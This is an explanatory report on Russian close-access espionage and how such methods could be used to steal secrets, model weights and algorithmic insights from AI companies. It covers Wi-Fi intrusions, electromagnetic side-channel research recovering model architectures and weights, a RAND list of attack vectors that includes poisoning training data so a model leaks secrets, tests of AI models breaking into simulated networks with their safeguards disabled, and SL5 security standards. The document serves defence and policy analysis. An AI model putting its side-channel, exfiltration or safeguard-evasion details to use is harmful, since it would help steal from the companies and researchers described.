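Nobody has publicly established how the hackers broke into the hotel devices. ReliaQuest suspects, with low-to-medium confidence, that they found management pages exposed to the internet and logged in with weak or reused administrator passwords. It could not examine the devices closely enough to confirm this.

Microsoft noticed that many of the affected networks used similar equipment and management systems. It suggests that the hackers may have gained access to a service that several venues share, instead of breaking into each hotel separately. In early September, Bastille (2026), which sells wireless security products, still said the method was under investigation.

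If weak passwords were the cause, a hotel could protect itself by changing them and closing the management page to outsiders. A hotel that took these precautions could still expose its guests if the cause was a shared supplier, and a traveler would be no safer choosing a better hotel. Both explanations could be true, for example if hackers guessed a password at a company that manages Wi-Fi for many venues. Microsoft's observation makes a shared weakness plausible, but hotels often buy from the same few suppliers, so similar equipment alone does not prove it.

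### Lausanne compared with CaptiveCrunch

In both cases, the victims were people traveling for work who used the Wi-Fi at their hotel or conference. In 2016 the GRU sent two officers for four nights to reach the guests of two hotels. The 2026 hackers covered many venues at once for at least two and a half months, and there is no public evidence that they sent anyone to those venues.

Traveling gave the officers in Lausanne more control over whom they reached. They knew which conference the anti-doping officials would attend, and they took rooms in the right hotels. If a hotel's own Wi-Fi devices had been too well protected, they could have tried to imitate its network with the equipment they had brought. The remote hackers had to wait for interesting guests to come to hotels they had already compromised. They could have tried to break into a particular conference venue, but would have needed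 to find a weakness in its equipment in time.

The operations also came to light in different ways. In Lausanne, an official happened to find a forged message in the sent-mail folder. CaptiveCrunch affected employees of many companies, some of them apparently ReliaQuest's customers, and their devices kept contacting the same few addresses. Unless someone is following them, two officers in one hotel for four nights leave much less evidence for security companies to connect than a large campaign does.

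### Remote and physical proximity

The five best-documented operations differ in what was near the target and in who noticed.

| Operation | What was near the target | What the hackers depended on | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lausanne, 2016 | Two officers with Wi-Fi equipment in the hotels | Knowing where officials were staying | An official found a forged email |
| The Hague, 2018 | Four officers and an antenna in a rented car | Going unnoticed beside the building | Intelligence services followed the team |
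| Washington, 2022 | A hacked computer across the street | Guessed passwords, Wi-Fi without a second factor | Volexity saw unusual activity on its client's network |
| Routers, 2025 to 2026 | The victim's own router | Outdated routers, users who ignored a warning | Security companies and agencies traced the hackers' servers |
| Hotel portals, 2026 | The hotel's Wi-Fi device | Access to that device, guests who trusted its pages | ReliaQuest and Microsoft traced redirected traffic |

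With remote methods, counterintelligence services have no travelling team to follow. Detection depends on the target monitoring its own network, or on companies such as Lumen that can see traffic across many networks. The target has a better chance of detecting an intrusion than the OPCW did, because the intruder eventually has to act on the target's network. But in Washington, even a hired security company thought for a month that the intruders had gone.

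Remote access has probably reduced the GRU's need to travel, though it is impossible to say by how much. A team on site would still be useful where the target's neighbors are too far away or too well defended, or where the GRU has no password and wants to capture one over the air.

Attribution is also much harder without a team to catch. Six months after stopping the four men in The Hague, the Dutch published their names, photographs and taxi receipt. Volexity needed more than two years to identify the group behind the Washington intrusion, and it has not publicly named anyone who took part.

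## What a team outside the building could take from an AI company

By early December 2026, no government, court or company had publicly described a Russian close-access operation against an AI company or an AI data center. The closest case is the SVR's 2026 hotel Wi-Fi campaign, which apparently reached business travelers remotely.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The Hague operation became public because a government caught the team and decided to embarrass Moscow. A company that found an unfamiliar device on its Wi-Fi might not know who had put it there, and it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Nobody has publicly named the Washington organization whose network Unit 26165 entered from across the street.

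### What RAND's experts feared most

Much of the public evidence is expert opinion because there are no cases to study. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, lists 44 distinct techniques, or attack vectors, for stealing algorithmic insights, the know-how behind better AI systems.

The study adapted 2024 RAND research on model weights and drew on interviews with eight experts and a search of published work for real cases. Twenty specialists, ten meeting in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten taking part remotely, judged whether each technique was feasible for five classes of attacker. The classes ranged from one person with limited security experience, several days and up to $1,000 to a state operation with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

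The scores, from one to five, combine the specialists' yes-or-no answers, so a high score means that many of them thought an attack possible, not that it happens often. Three participants specialized in human intelligence, three in hardware security and only one in radio attacks, so the ratings for Wi-Fi methods depend mostly on people from other fields.

Of the 44 techniques, 38 come from the earlier study of model weights and six are new. Three of the new ones involve watching or listening at close range, whether from outside the premises, through a device hidden inside, or over someone's shoulder. The other three are drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, getting them from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

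Physical and nearby collection makes up a large part of the list. Eighteen techniques fall into two categories, one for unexpected access to data or networks and the other for physical access to equipment. They include wiretaps, radio attacks on Wi-Fi equipment, the theft of a laptop from a hotel room, armed break-ins and military takeovers. Some don't require a spy nearby. For example, hackers can take over a meeting-room microphone from another country.

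The participants worried most about human intelligence threats, which they rated as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker. These include bribery, extortion, seduction and job candidates whom a foreign service has trained and placed. They also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees.

These ratings suggest that a spy might learn more by talking to an AI researcher at a party than by parking outside the office. Spies can also combine the two approaches, since one who befriends an employee may find out which accounts are worth stealing.

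### City offices

Of the things a nearby spy could want from an AI company's city office, credentials are probably the easiest to use. An employee's login may give access to email, chat, shared documents and code, and the GRU has stolen logins in most of its known Wi-Fi operations. A team could try to capture a login wirelessly, or hackers could use a stolen password through a neighbor's computer, as they did in Washington.

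Conversations and screens remain exposed even if the Wi-Fi is secure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a handheld directional microphone with an effective range of 150 meters. They also describe how American drug agents in 1980 used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts to obtain sensitive information just by looking, about half of them in under 15 minutes. The testers observed in person, so the result applies more to visitors than to someone in a car.

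Some algorithmic insights fit into a few sentences, so an eavesdropper could learn them. Workshop participants thought the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Other insights consist of tens of thousands of lines of code for training a model, which is too much to learn by eavesdropping.

The listener also needs to recognize what is valuable. Researchers discuss many ideas that later fail, and an intelligence officer without training in machine learning may not know which ones matter. The team can partly solve this problem by recording conversations for experts at home to study, or by gaining access to company documents, where researchers write down what worked and what didn't.

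Model weights are harder to get from an office because a careful company keeps them on servers elsewhere. An outsider would need to use the account of someone with access to those servers, then get past any further checks.

### Traveling staff

Employees away from the office lose the protection of the company's network and guards but often keep their access to its systems. The GRU officers in Lausanne exploited this in 2016, and the SVR's hackers did so again ten years later. TechCentral.ie's *Russian hackers target hotel Wi-Fi to steal corporate data* (2026) says the later campaign targeted conference venues as well as hotels. AI researchers attend large conferences whose dates and speakers are public months in advance, so a spy could plan to target them there, much as the GRU did with anti-doping officials.

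A conference also gives a spy a good excuse to ask technical questions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define elicitation as an apparently innocent conversation that a spy steers toward secrets. They think AI researchers are especially exposed to it because their field values open discussion and they may not know which details their employer wants to protect. A researcher may never realize it happened, in which case the company won't know to investigate.

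Laptops are at risk even when they are offline. Reportedly, countries often get into travelers' devices at airports under the pretext of a security inspection, and capable services can reach devices left in hotel rooms. A research laptop may hold code, notes and a logged-in session. Full-disk encryption helps if a thief takes a laptop that is switched off, but much less if the owner has to unlock it for an official.

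Working from home carries some of the same risks. The Romanian Intelligence Service's *SRI worked alongside the international community* (2026) lists internet search history among the data that the GRU collected through hacked routers. A researcher's searches could show which problems a team is working on, but would rarely show how it solved them.

### Data centers

Data centers hold the weights, but in some ways they expose less to an outsider than an office does. Their servers communicate over cables rather than Wi-Fi. Few researchers work in the building, so someone listening in would hear little of value. Many large data centers stand on their own grounds, out of Wi-Fi range of a neighbor's laptop.

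Someone outside the fence might still pick up the Wi-Fi that guards, technicians and contractors use. How useful that is depends on what else the network connects to. If it only gives visitors internet access, an intruder gains very little, but a connection to building controls or administrators' computers would be much more serious. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the theft of data from the retailer Target, where the attackers got in through a heating and ventilation contractor. Data centers also depend on outside companies for cooling and maintenance.

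According to the paper, stealing the weights themselves through a faint stray signal is impractical because they are too large. A key or password is small enough to steal this way, and it may open the system that holds the weights.

| Setting | Credentials | Conversations and screens | Algorithmic insights | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City office | Logins for Wi-Fi, email and code | Meetings, calls, whiteboards | Documents, code, overheard ideas | Only through an account that can reach them |
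| Travel and home | Passwords and tokens on outside networks | Conference talk, laptop screens | Files on the laptop, answers to friendly questions | Only if the company allows remote access |
| Data center | Logins of technicians and contractors | Little research talk | Code on the servers | On site, but hard to reach from outside |

### How long the copying would take

Size determines which of these assets a team could copy out over its own radio link. This example assumes that the link carries 20 megabits per second, a modest speed for a mobile connection from a parked car, and that the weights fill 2 terabytes, the size of a model with one trillion parameters stored at two bytes each. These figures do not describe any particular company.

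The link moves 20 megabits, or 2.5 megabytes, per second. At that speed, the weights would take a little over nine days to send. A 10-gigabyte mailbox, about the size of the one the GRU took from an American anti-doping official in 2016, would take 67 minutes. A page of text would take about a thousandth of a second.

At this speed, a team would have to leave its rental car outside the office for nine days to copy the whole file. The team in The Hague planned to leave the city four days after it parked its car. Even copying without a break, it could have taken less than half of the file in that time.

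Nearby attackers could steal weights despite this calculation, because the radio link only has to carry enough data to get them into the network. The GRU's teams passed their access to colleagues in Russia, who could copy data over the victim's own internet connection long after the team had gone home. At one gigabit per second, copying the mailbox would take 80 seconds and copying the weights would take less than four and a half hours.

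The damage then depends on how far the team can get from the first machine or account. In the anti-doping cases, the hackers spread much further at the Canadian agency than at the American one. In Washington, one overlooked link between the guest Wi-Fi and the wired network was enough to let the hackers spread. An AI company whose office network has no route to the weights would lose much less from a Wi-Fi break-in than one where a researcher's ordinary login gives access to everything.

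The company can also monitor outgoing data. Two terabytes going to an unfamiliar address in one night should attract attention, even at a company that moves large files every day. A thief could instead copy 100 gigabytes a day for 20 days, which is plausible because the intruders in the Canadian network stayed for over a month.

Monitoring traffic volume is much less useful for protecting insights, because a training method may fit into one short document that looks like any other web traffic when it leaves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore put more emphasis on limiting how many people and devices have the complete idea.

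### Why Russia might send a team

The GRU usually sent people when remote hacking had fallen short, and the hackers in Washington turned to Wi-Fi for the same reason. Leading AI companies have strong reasons to improve their defenses against remote hacking. If they succeed, a service that still wants what is inside will gain more from getting near the building.

Such a trip would also be cheap for a state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assume that a standard operation by a leading state may involve about 100 people for a year and cost up to $10 million, and that the most capable countries can run more than 100 of these each year. Four officers, a rental car and a few hotel rooms would take a small part of that budget. Russia could also hire locals, as it allegedly did to map Wi-Fi networks in The Hague.

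Russia also has a plausible motive. A KCSI essay on Russia's AI strategy argues that Russia is far behind the United States and China, and that sanctions have pushed it back to Cold War methods of getting technology. Algorithmic insights could help a country that cannot buy enough chips catch up, because they reduce the number it needs. According to an estimate used by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

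### Why it might not

The lack of chips also weakens this motive. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Russia could pass it on to a better-equipped partner, but that is a less direct reason to run a risky operation. Stolen weights would be more immediately useful, because running a model takes far less hardware than training one, but they are the asset a team outside an office is least likely to reach.

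The GRU's known travelling teams pursued political targets, such as the anti-doping agencies and the chemical weapons watchdog. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Russian bears in cyberspace* describes a similar focus in more recent remote operations, with the GRU targeting transport and logistics companies in countries that support Ukraine and the SVR targeting European diplomats. An AI company doesn't obviously fit this pattern.

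Unit 26165 also hacks technology companies, such as the shipbuilder and the aircraft engine maker that Symantec identified, which weakens this argument. An AI company may also have political value to Moscow if it works for Western governments or armed forces. The GRU might then want the company's email more than its training methods, and it has stolen email before. But nothing public suggests that the GRU sent anyone to the shipbuilder or the engine maker, so these cases are better evidence that it wants technology than that it would send a team to get it.

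A better reason for doubt is that a close-access team costs more than the alternatives. Phishing is cheap and safe for the hackers, and it still works. An insider already has a pass and a login, and knows which files matter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 American indictment of a Chinese national who allegedly uploaded an American technology company's proprietary information while working there.

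Russia can also gain close access without sending a team. It can hack a neighbor's computer or an employee's router, and it can watch a site through other people's cameras. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, describes an operation to track Western aid to Ukraine in which GRU hackers, according to Western agencies, gained access to more than 10,000 cameras. A hacked camera in a lobby or across the street could show who comes to an office and when.

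RAND's experts disagreed about how seriously to take physical attacks. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought it essential against states. Each group may be generalizing from the attacks it has seen, since cybersecurity specialists mostly investigate remote break-ins and former intelligence officers know about operations that never became public.

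On the public evidence, an AI company is unlikely to lose its secrets first to a visiting Russian team. Phishing, a compromised supplier or an employee is a more likely cause. The risk is higher for a company that has blocked most remote attacks and holds something Russia badly wants. Such a company might never learn of a failed attempt.

### How cheap AI hacking changes the choice

AI could make both remote hacking and close access more attractive. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network was its hardest test so far, and the designers had not deliberately left a way in. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

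*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test in which AI models attacked a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. The models started with a connection to the network but no login, and had to take control of the research division's Windows systems by recovering an administrator's hashed password. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

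Someone near a building might obtain something like a network connection without a login. If a model can do the rest of the intrusion in a day, the person on the spot needs less skill and time. A hired local could provide the connection, and software could do the work that used to require an officer like Serebriakov.

A flaw in the test makes this comparison closer. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore better evidence of what an intruder can do from a good position than of how easily one can get in from the internet.

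The same models can also help hackers who stay at home look for weaknesses in a company's internet services or break into its neighbors' networks. If hacking ten neighbors costs a few thousand dollars, sending four officers abroad is harder to justify. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says AI has made the attackers faster and reduced their costs, though the weaknesses they exploit are not new.

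This rise is recent. As late as September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) said that nobody had observed an increase in attacks comparable to the record number of software patches that summer. The NCSC's account is also about attackers in general, not the GRU.

In several ways, the AISI test was easier than attacking a well-run AI company. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to alarms. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. To get the same results, Russia would have to get around the safeguards in the public versions or use a model without them. The NCSC says attackers already use cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

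*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives a more cautious picture. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all the simulated network attacks in one group of tests, but in only 52 percent of the tests that measured evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and AISI used different tests, so their results don't contradict each other. A company that watches its network closely may still catch an AI-driven intruder, whether it gets in over the internet or from the parking lot.

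Cheap AI hacking probably reduces hackers' need to travel to most targets. For the few targets that still resist remote attack, it makes a brief visit more useful, because a person with little training could set up a connection for a model to exploit. This second effect is more speculative, since no known Russian operation has worked this way.

NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) concludes that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. By lowering costs, AI could still change which targets Russia considers worth the effort. Russia might spend a few hundred dollars on computing, plus a local's fee, to target a small AI company that would never have justified a trip by four officers.

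## Signals that leak from computers through walls

A spy who cannot get into a company's network could try to pick up the faint signals that its computers give off as they work. There is no public evidence that Unit 26165 has done this. Its documented close-access operations targeted Wi-Fi, which computers transmit on purpose. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that the GRU can't do it, because a receiver that only listens leaves nothing in the target's logs. Researchers have tried the method on AI hardware, and their measurements give some idea of what a listener outside a building could learn.

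### Why working electronics give off signals

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little electric charge, and the changing current creates a changing electromagnetic field around it. *ClawGuard* (2026), a paper on using these signals to detect hijacked AI agents, gives a rough formula for the power that the switching takes:

P ≈ α × C × V² × f

Here α is how much of the circuit is switching, C is its capacitance (which determines how much charge each switch moves), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. The running program changes α from moment to moment, so a chip multiplying large tables of numbers gives off a different signal from one waiting for data.

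Many of these fields are too weak to detect beyond a few centimeters. The signals from clocks, the regular pulses that keep a chip's parts in step, travel much farther. These signals can grow stronger and weaker with the chip's activity, like the carrier wave of an AM radio station. In a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing, the memory clock's signal is especially easy to detect and can reveal when the GPU is reading or writing a lot of data.

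A listener learns a secret only if the secret affects the signal. Sella Nevo of RAND gives an example in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024). RSA, a common type of encryption, can perform a series of squarings and multiplications whose order depends on the secret key. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who tracks the power closely enough can work out the key within minutes. The attack is old, and well-written software now performs the same sequence of operations whatever the key is.

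### Distance, walls and noise

In open space, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so a listener who moves twice as far away receives a quarter as much. Ordinary walls only partly block the signal. For *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2021), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues tested six consumer graphics cards and could often detect the memory clock's signal from 6 meters away, the longest distance their office allowed. A plaster wall absorbed at most about a quarter of the signal's power, and a 15-centimeter concrete wall absorbed between 63 and 86 percent.

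An all-metal computer case weakened the signal in some directions, but in many others the researchers still received it from 3 meters or more. They also taped shielding fabric to a case, which hid the signal from simple analysis but not from better processing.

Noise is often a bigger obstacle. An antenna picks up the processor, memory, power supply and other parts of the machine all at once, along with nearby electronics. If the computer repeats the same calculation, a listener can average many recordings so that random noise partly cancels out. Averaging 100 recordings reduces the noise power by a factor of 100, enough to make up for being ten times as far away. No distance is therefore completely safe, but a listener farther away needs more recordings, which take longer to collect and require the target to keep repeating the calculation.

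Zhan and colleagues could tell from 6 meters away which of 50 popular websites a person had opened, with up to 93.2 percent accuracy. They could also detect when someone pressed a key, but not which key.

### Recovering a model's architecture

A model's architecture (the types, sizes and arrangement of its layers) leaks relatively easily because each type of layer uses the GPU's memory in its own way, for long enough to leave a visible pattern. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia and Xiao, 2021) recovered architectures with a $3 sensor on a GPU's power cable. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) identified layers running on an RTX 2080, a consumer card, from 2 meters away through an office wall. The raw signal was barely readable, but processing recovered most of the patterns.

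The most thorough test appears in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026), by Xiao, Feng and colleagues at Zhejiang University, the National University of Singapore and KAIST in South Korea. They trained a neural network on signals from known models, then tested it on 260 architectures it had not seen, using five consumer graphics cards, one at a time. From 1 meter away, with a receiver that fit in a backpack, the system matched 97.6 percent of the signal to the right type of layer and estimated 94 percent of the layers' settings correctly.

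The researchers tested how distance and walls affected accuracy on one of the cards, an RTX 3060 Ti. At 5 meters the system got about 87 percent of the layers and 82 percent of the settings right, but at 7 meters its accuracy on layers fell to 42 percent. Through wood, glass or concrete, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent for layers and at least 85 percent for settings. In a preliminary trial, a larger antenna worked from just over 10 meters.

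A spy would get the best results by collecting training data on the same type of GPU as the target's. When Xiao and colleagues trained the system on one generation of cards and tested it on another, it identified only 70.5 percent of the layers on average. It also had difficulty with unconventional designs that were missing from its training data. This seriously limits its use against a leading AI company, where unusual designs are the most valuable to steal.

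### Recovering weights

Weights are much harder to recover because there are so many and each has only a tiny effect on the signal. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) opened a Jetson Nano and a Jetson Orin Nano, small Nvidia computers made for devices such as cameras and drones, and placed a probe at the chip. They needed to know the model's architecture and its inputs. For each weight, they predicted how the signal would vary under each possible value and kept the value that best fit the recordings.

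This worked, but slowly. Recording took one to ten days, preparation took another day or two, and the analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At five minutes per weight, analyzing a model with one trillion weights would take about 9.5 million years. The work is easy to divide, but even a million copies of the researchers' setup would need more than nine years.

Some of the same researchers improved the method in *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026). They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a very small network, again with a probe at the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano. They also tried the method from a distance, on an RTX 4090 consumer card running Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights.

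The researchers placed the antenna 1 meter away, behind glass, and assumed that the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth. They tested three parts of the model, each time with 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The researchers conclude that exploiting the leak from a distance is "not yet practical".

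A thief may not need every weight. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of additional weights, and a thief who has the open model needs to steal only the additional weights. This would not help against a company that trains its own model and keeps all the weights secret.

### Recovering text and keys

A model's output can leak too. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, ran the same small Llama model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with a probe right at the processor. They were 97.2 percent accurate at identifying which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", the model had produced. When a word was missing from their training recordings, it was still among their top 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 candidates, 67 percent of the time. They could also reconstruct the general meaning of some prompts.

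The test conditions favored the attack because the researchers fixed the processor's speed and, in the main test, the model always gave a two-word reply with the sensitive word second. They present the attack as a danger to devices in accessible places rather than to strictly controlled servers.

A cryptographic key may have only 256 bits, and a computer may use it thousands of times, which gives a distant listener many recordings to average. *Kraken* cites earlier work that attacked AES, a standard encryption method, from a distance. But Zhan and colleagues say this kind of research relies on chips that combine a processor with a radio transmitter, which accidentally broadcasts the processor's noise along with its own signal. Server processors normally have no such transmitter. In an earlier attack on AES running on a GPU, the researchers had to remove the heat sink and put a probe close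 to the chip. None of these experiments extracted a key from a server that protects model weights.

### From one device to a hall of thousands

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp tested the hardware most similar to that in a real AI data center. They clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a data center GPU. From five-second recordings, they could tell with 97 percent accuracy whether it was training a model, running one or doing something other than AI. They wanted to help inspectors check compliance with AI agreements. They did not try to recover architectures, weights or text, and they did not test whether an antenna could pick up the signal through the air.

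The research training program MATS has a page, *Gabriel Kulp*, that lists stealing prompts, responses or weights from such a GPU as something Kulp's group there wants to demonstrate. This suggests that whether it can be done is still an open question.

| Study | Hardware | Position of the sensor | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Consumer graphics cards | Up to 6 meters away, or behind a wall | Architecture |
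| *Kraken*, distant test | One consumer graphics card | 1 meter away, behind glass | One weight at a time, not always exactly |
| *BarraCUDA* | Small Jetson computers, opened | At the chip | Weights |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | At the processor | Words and the gist of prompts |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One data center GPU | Around the power cable | Type of work |

Data centers differ from these tests in ways that mostly favor the defender. The distant attacks on architecture relied on memory chips mounted beside the GPU. The H200's memory is in the same package as the processor and has much shorter wires, so it may radiate less, but these studies did not measure it. Servers are also in metal racks, while many consumer computers have a glass or plastic side panel.

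The other GPUs in the hall would add a lot of noise. If the target is one of 10,000 identical GPUs, all about equally far from the antenna, and the others' signals behave like random noise, the target contributes only one ten-thousandth of the power. To average out that noise, a listener would need 10,000 times as many recordings, or 20 billion instead of the two million in the *Kraken* test.

This is a rough estimate. A directional antenna would exclude signals from part of the hall. Zhan and colleagues were able to tell two similar cards apart by slight differences in their clocks, but nobody has shown that this works for thousands of cards.

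GPU signals may be easier to pick up during training, because many GPUs do the same type of work at nearly the same time and their signals could add up. An outsider might learn when a training run starts and stops, or how long each step takes. This would reveal something about the company's schedule but not the model's weights, which keep changing during training, so a listener cannot average many recordings of the same values. The weights stay fixed once the finished model is in use, but the GPUs may then be answering many users at once.

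None of these studies measured the signal from a data center GPU at a distance, from a full rack, or from outside a working hall. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the GPUs that share a large model, but leave this to future work.

### Speech and screens are easier

The conditions in the experiments resemble an office more than a data center. A researcher may have a consumer graphics card in a glass-sided computer, with a plaster wall between it and the company next door. A neighbor could perhaps learn from the leaked signals how many layers an experimental model has. The neighbor might also learn this, and why the team chose that design, by listening to a meeting.

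Reading a visible screen is simpler still. It requires no matching GPU or library of signals, and it gives the actual text instead of a statistical guess. Passwords may also be easier to steal by sound. Nevo describes research in which a hacked phone on a desk identified a password from the different sounds of the keys on a nearby computer. Phones in meeting rooms and screens facing the street are more urgent problems for an AI company than emanations.

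### How much distance and shielding buy

A fence is already good protection for a data center on its own grounds. In the main tests by Xiao and colleagues, the useful limit was 6 meters. A listener 60 meters away receives a hundredth of the power available at that distance, and a listener 120 meters away receives a four-hundredth. However, a fence does not stop a contractor from hiding a receiver inside.

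Concrete walls block much less of the signal than metal shielding can if the shielding has no significant gaps. The walls that Zhan and colleagues measured weakened the signal about as much as moving the listener 1.6 to 2.7 times as far away. A metal enclosure that lets through one ten-thousandth of the power has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in distance, so a listener who could pick up the signal from 6 meters would have to come within about 6 centimeters. *Kraken* concludes that metal shielding would stop the distant leak, though not a probe inside the enclosure. Power cables also need filters where they leave the room, because a signal traveling along a wire does not fade as it would in open air.

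If the fence is 100 meters away, fully shielding a large hall is therefore hard to justify on the published experiments alone. Shielding makes more sense for the few machines that handle the most important keys, and for sites with close neighbors. Outside classified environments, data center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). A city office has no fence, but moving a sensitive computer from a shared wall to the middle of the floor costs almost nothing. If that increases its distance from the neighbor's antenna from 1 meter to 10, it cuts the signal as much as moving a fence from 6 meters to 60.

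## Security standards and defenses for AI offices and data centers

Most public discussion of AI companies' security relies on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sorts attackers into five classes by how much effort they can put into one operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a company needs to stop those attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

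| Level | Attackers it should stop | Effort behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but much more access |
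| SL4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the top security level. It says a system at a lower level will "likely" stop the class of attacker that level is meant for, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by its class of attacker.

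The GRU team in The Hague was running a standard state operation by RAND's criteria, the kind SL4 should stop. The team would rank low by size alone, since it had four men who planned to stay about a week, although they carried more cash than the SL2 budget. But RAND also counts state resources such as legal cover, and the team had diplomatic passports, help from an embassy and a hacking unit in Moscow.

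A company can protect different secrets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks spies are more interested in the weights. Its offices, where most of the insights are, would then be much easier for a travelling team to attack than its data centers.

### The SL5 Standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to write detailed requirements for the top level, SL5. It wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls, so it lists only what a company must add or change. The draft's ten families of controls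 cover access, software configuration, device identification, the physical site, program management, personnel, purchasing, the supply chain, communications and system integrity.

For buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the American directive on rooms for the most sensitive intelligence work. Fisher (2026), who manages facilities security at Honeywell Aerospace, writes in *Modernizing the Secure Area* that these rooms look much like ordinary offices apart from their unusual locks, heavy doors and lack of phones.

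Any system with a network path to protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone, an enclosed area that follows the applicable parts of ICD 705. A Red Zone has no windows unless a safety code requires them, and its walls must keep conversations from being heard outside. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the company stores its secrets.

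The draft bans wireless devices from a Red Zone and requires the company to remove or disable the wireless functions of all equipment inside. It also bans cameras, microphones and video conferencing. These rules would defeat the Wi-Fi methods in the GRU's known operations, because a Red Zone has no Wi-Fi to attack. A company may connect a city office, such as one in San Francisco, to its protected network only if the office meets the same requirements as the data center.

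Red Zones need radio shielding to contain emanations, and equipment on the power supply to keep signals from leaking out along the cables. Computers that process the protected models also go in shielded racks. Shielding matters more if the chips themselves leak. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research group IAPS, concludes that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against attacks that use such signals.

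The draft also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Hardware enforces the limit, so it works even if nobody notices the intruder. For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, a limit of 63 kilobytes per second would stretch the copying to about a year:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 63,000 bytes per second ≈ 32 million seconds ≈ 1 year

That is about 25 pages of plain text per second, enough for a group of researchers but far too little for a public chatbot with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. It also does little to protect insights, which may fit on a single page.

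### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided how strong the rack shielding must be. They cite an NSA specification but ask whether a reduced version would be enough. Judging by the published experiments, it probably would, because even moderate shielding would force an eavesdropper to come within centimeters. But SL5 is supposed to stop attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public research, so those experiments can't settle the question.

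The draft also leaves open how to classify Red Zones under the TEMPEST rules, which in government practice depends partly on how close an eavesdropper could get. It describes fences and controlled areas around a Red Zone as useful layers of protection and recommends considering them when choosing a site, but it sets no minimum distance from the street.

Government secure rooms need official accreditation. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its secure rooms, and the authors ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides less than official accreditation, because the person approving the rooms works for a company that has already paid for the building and wants to use it.

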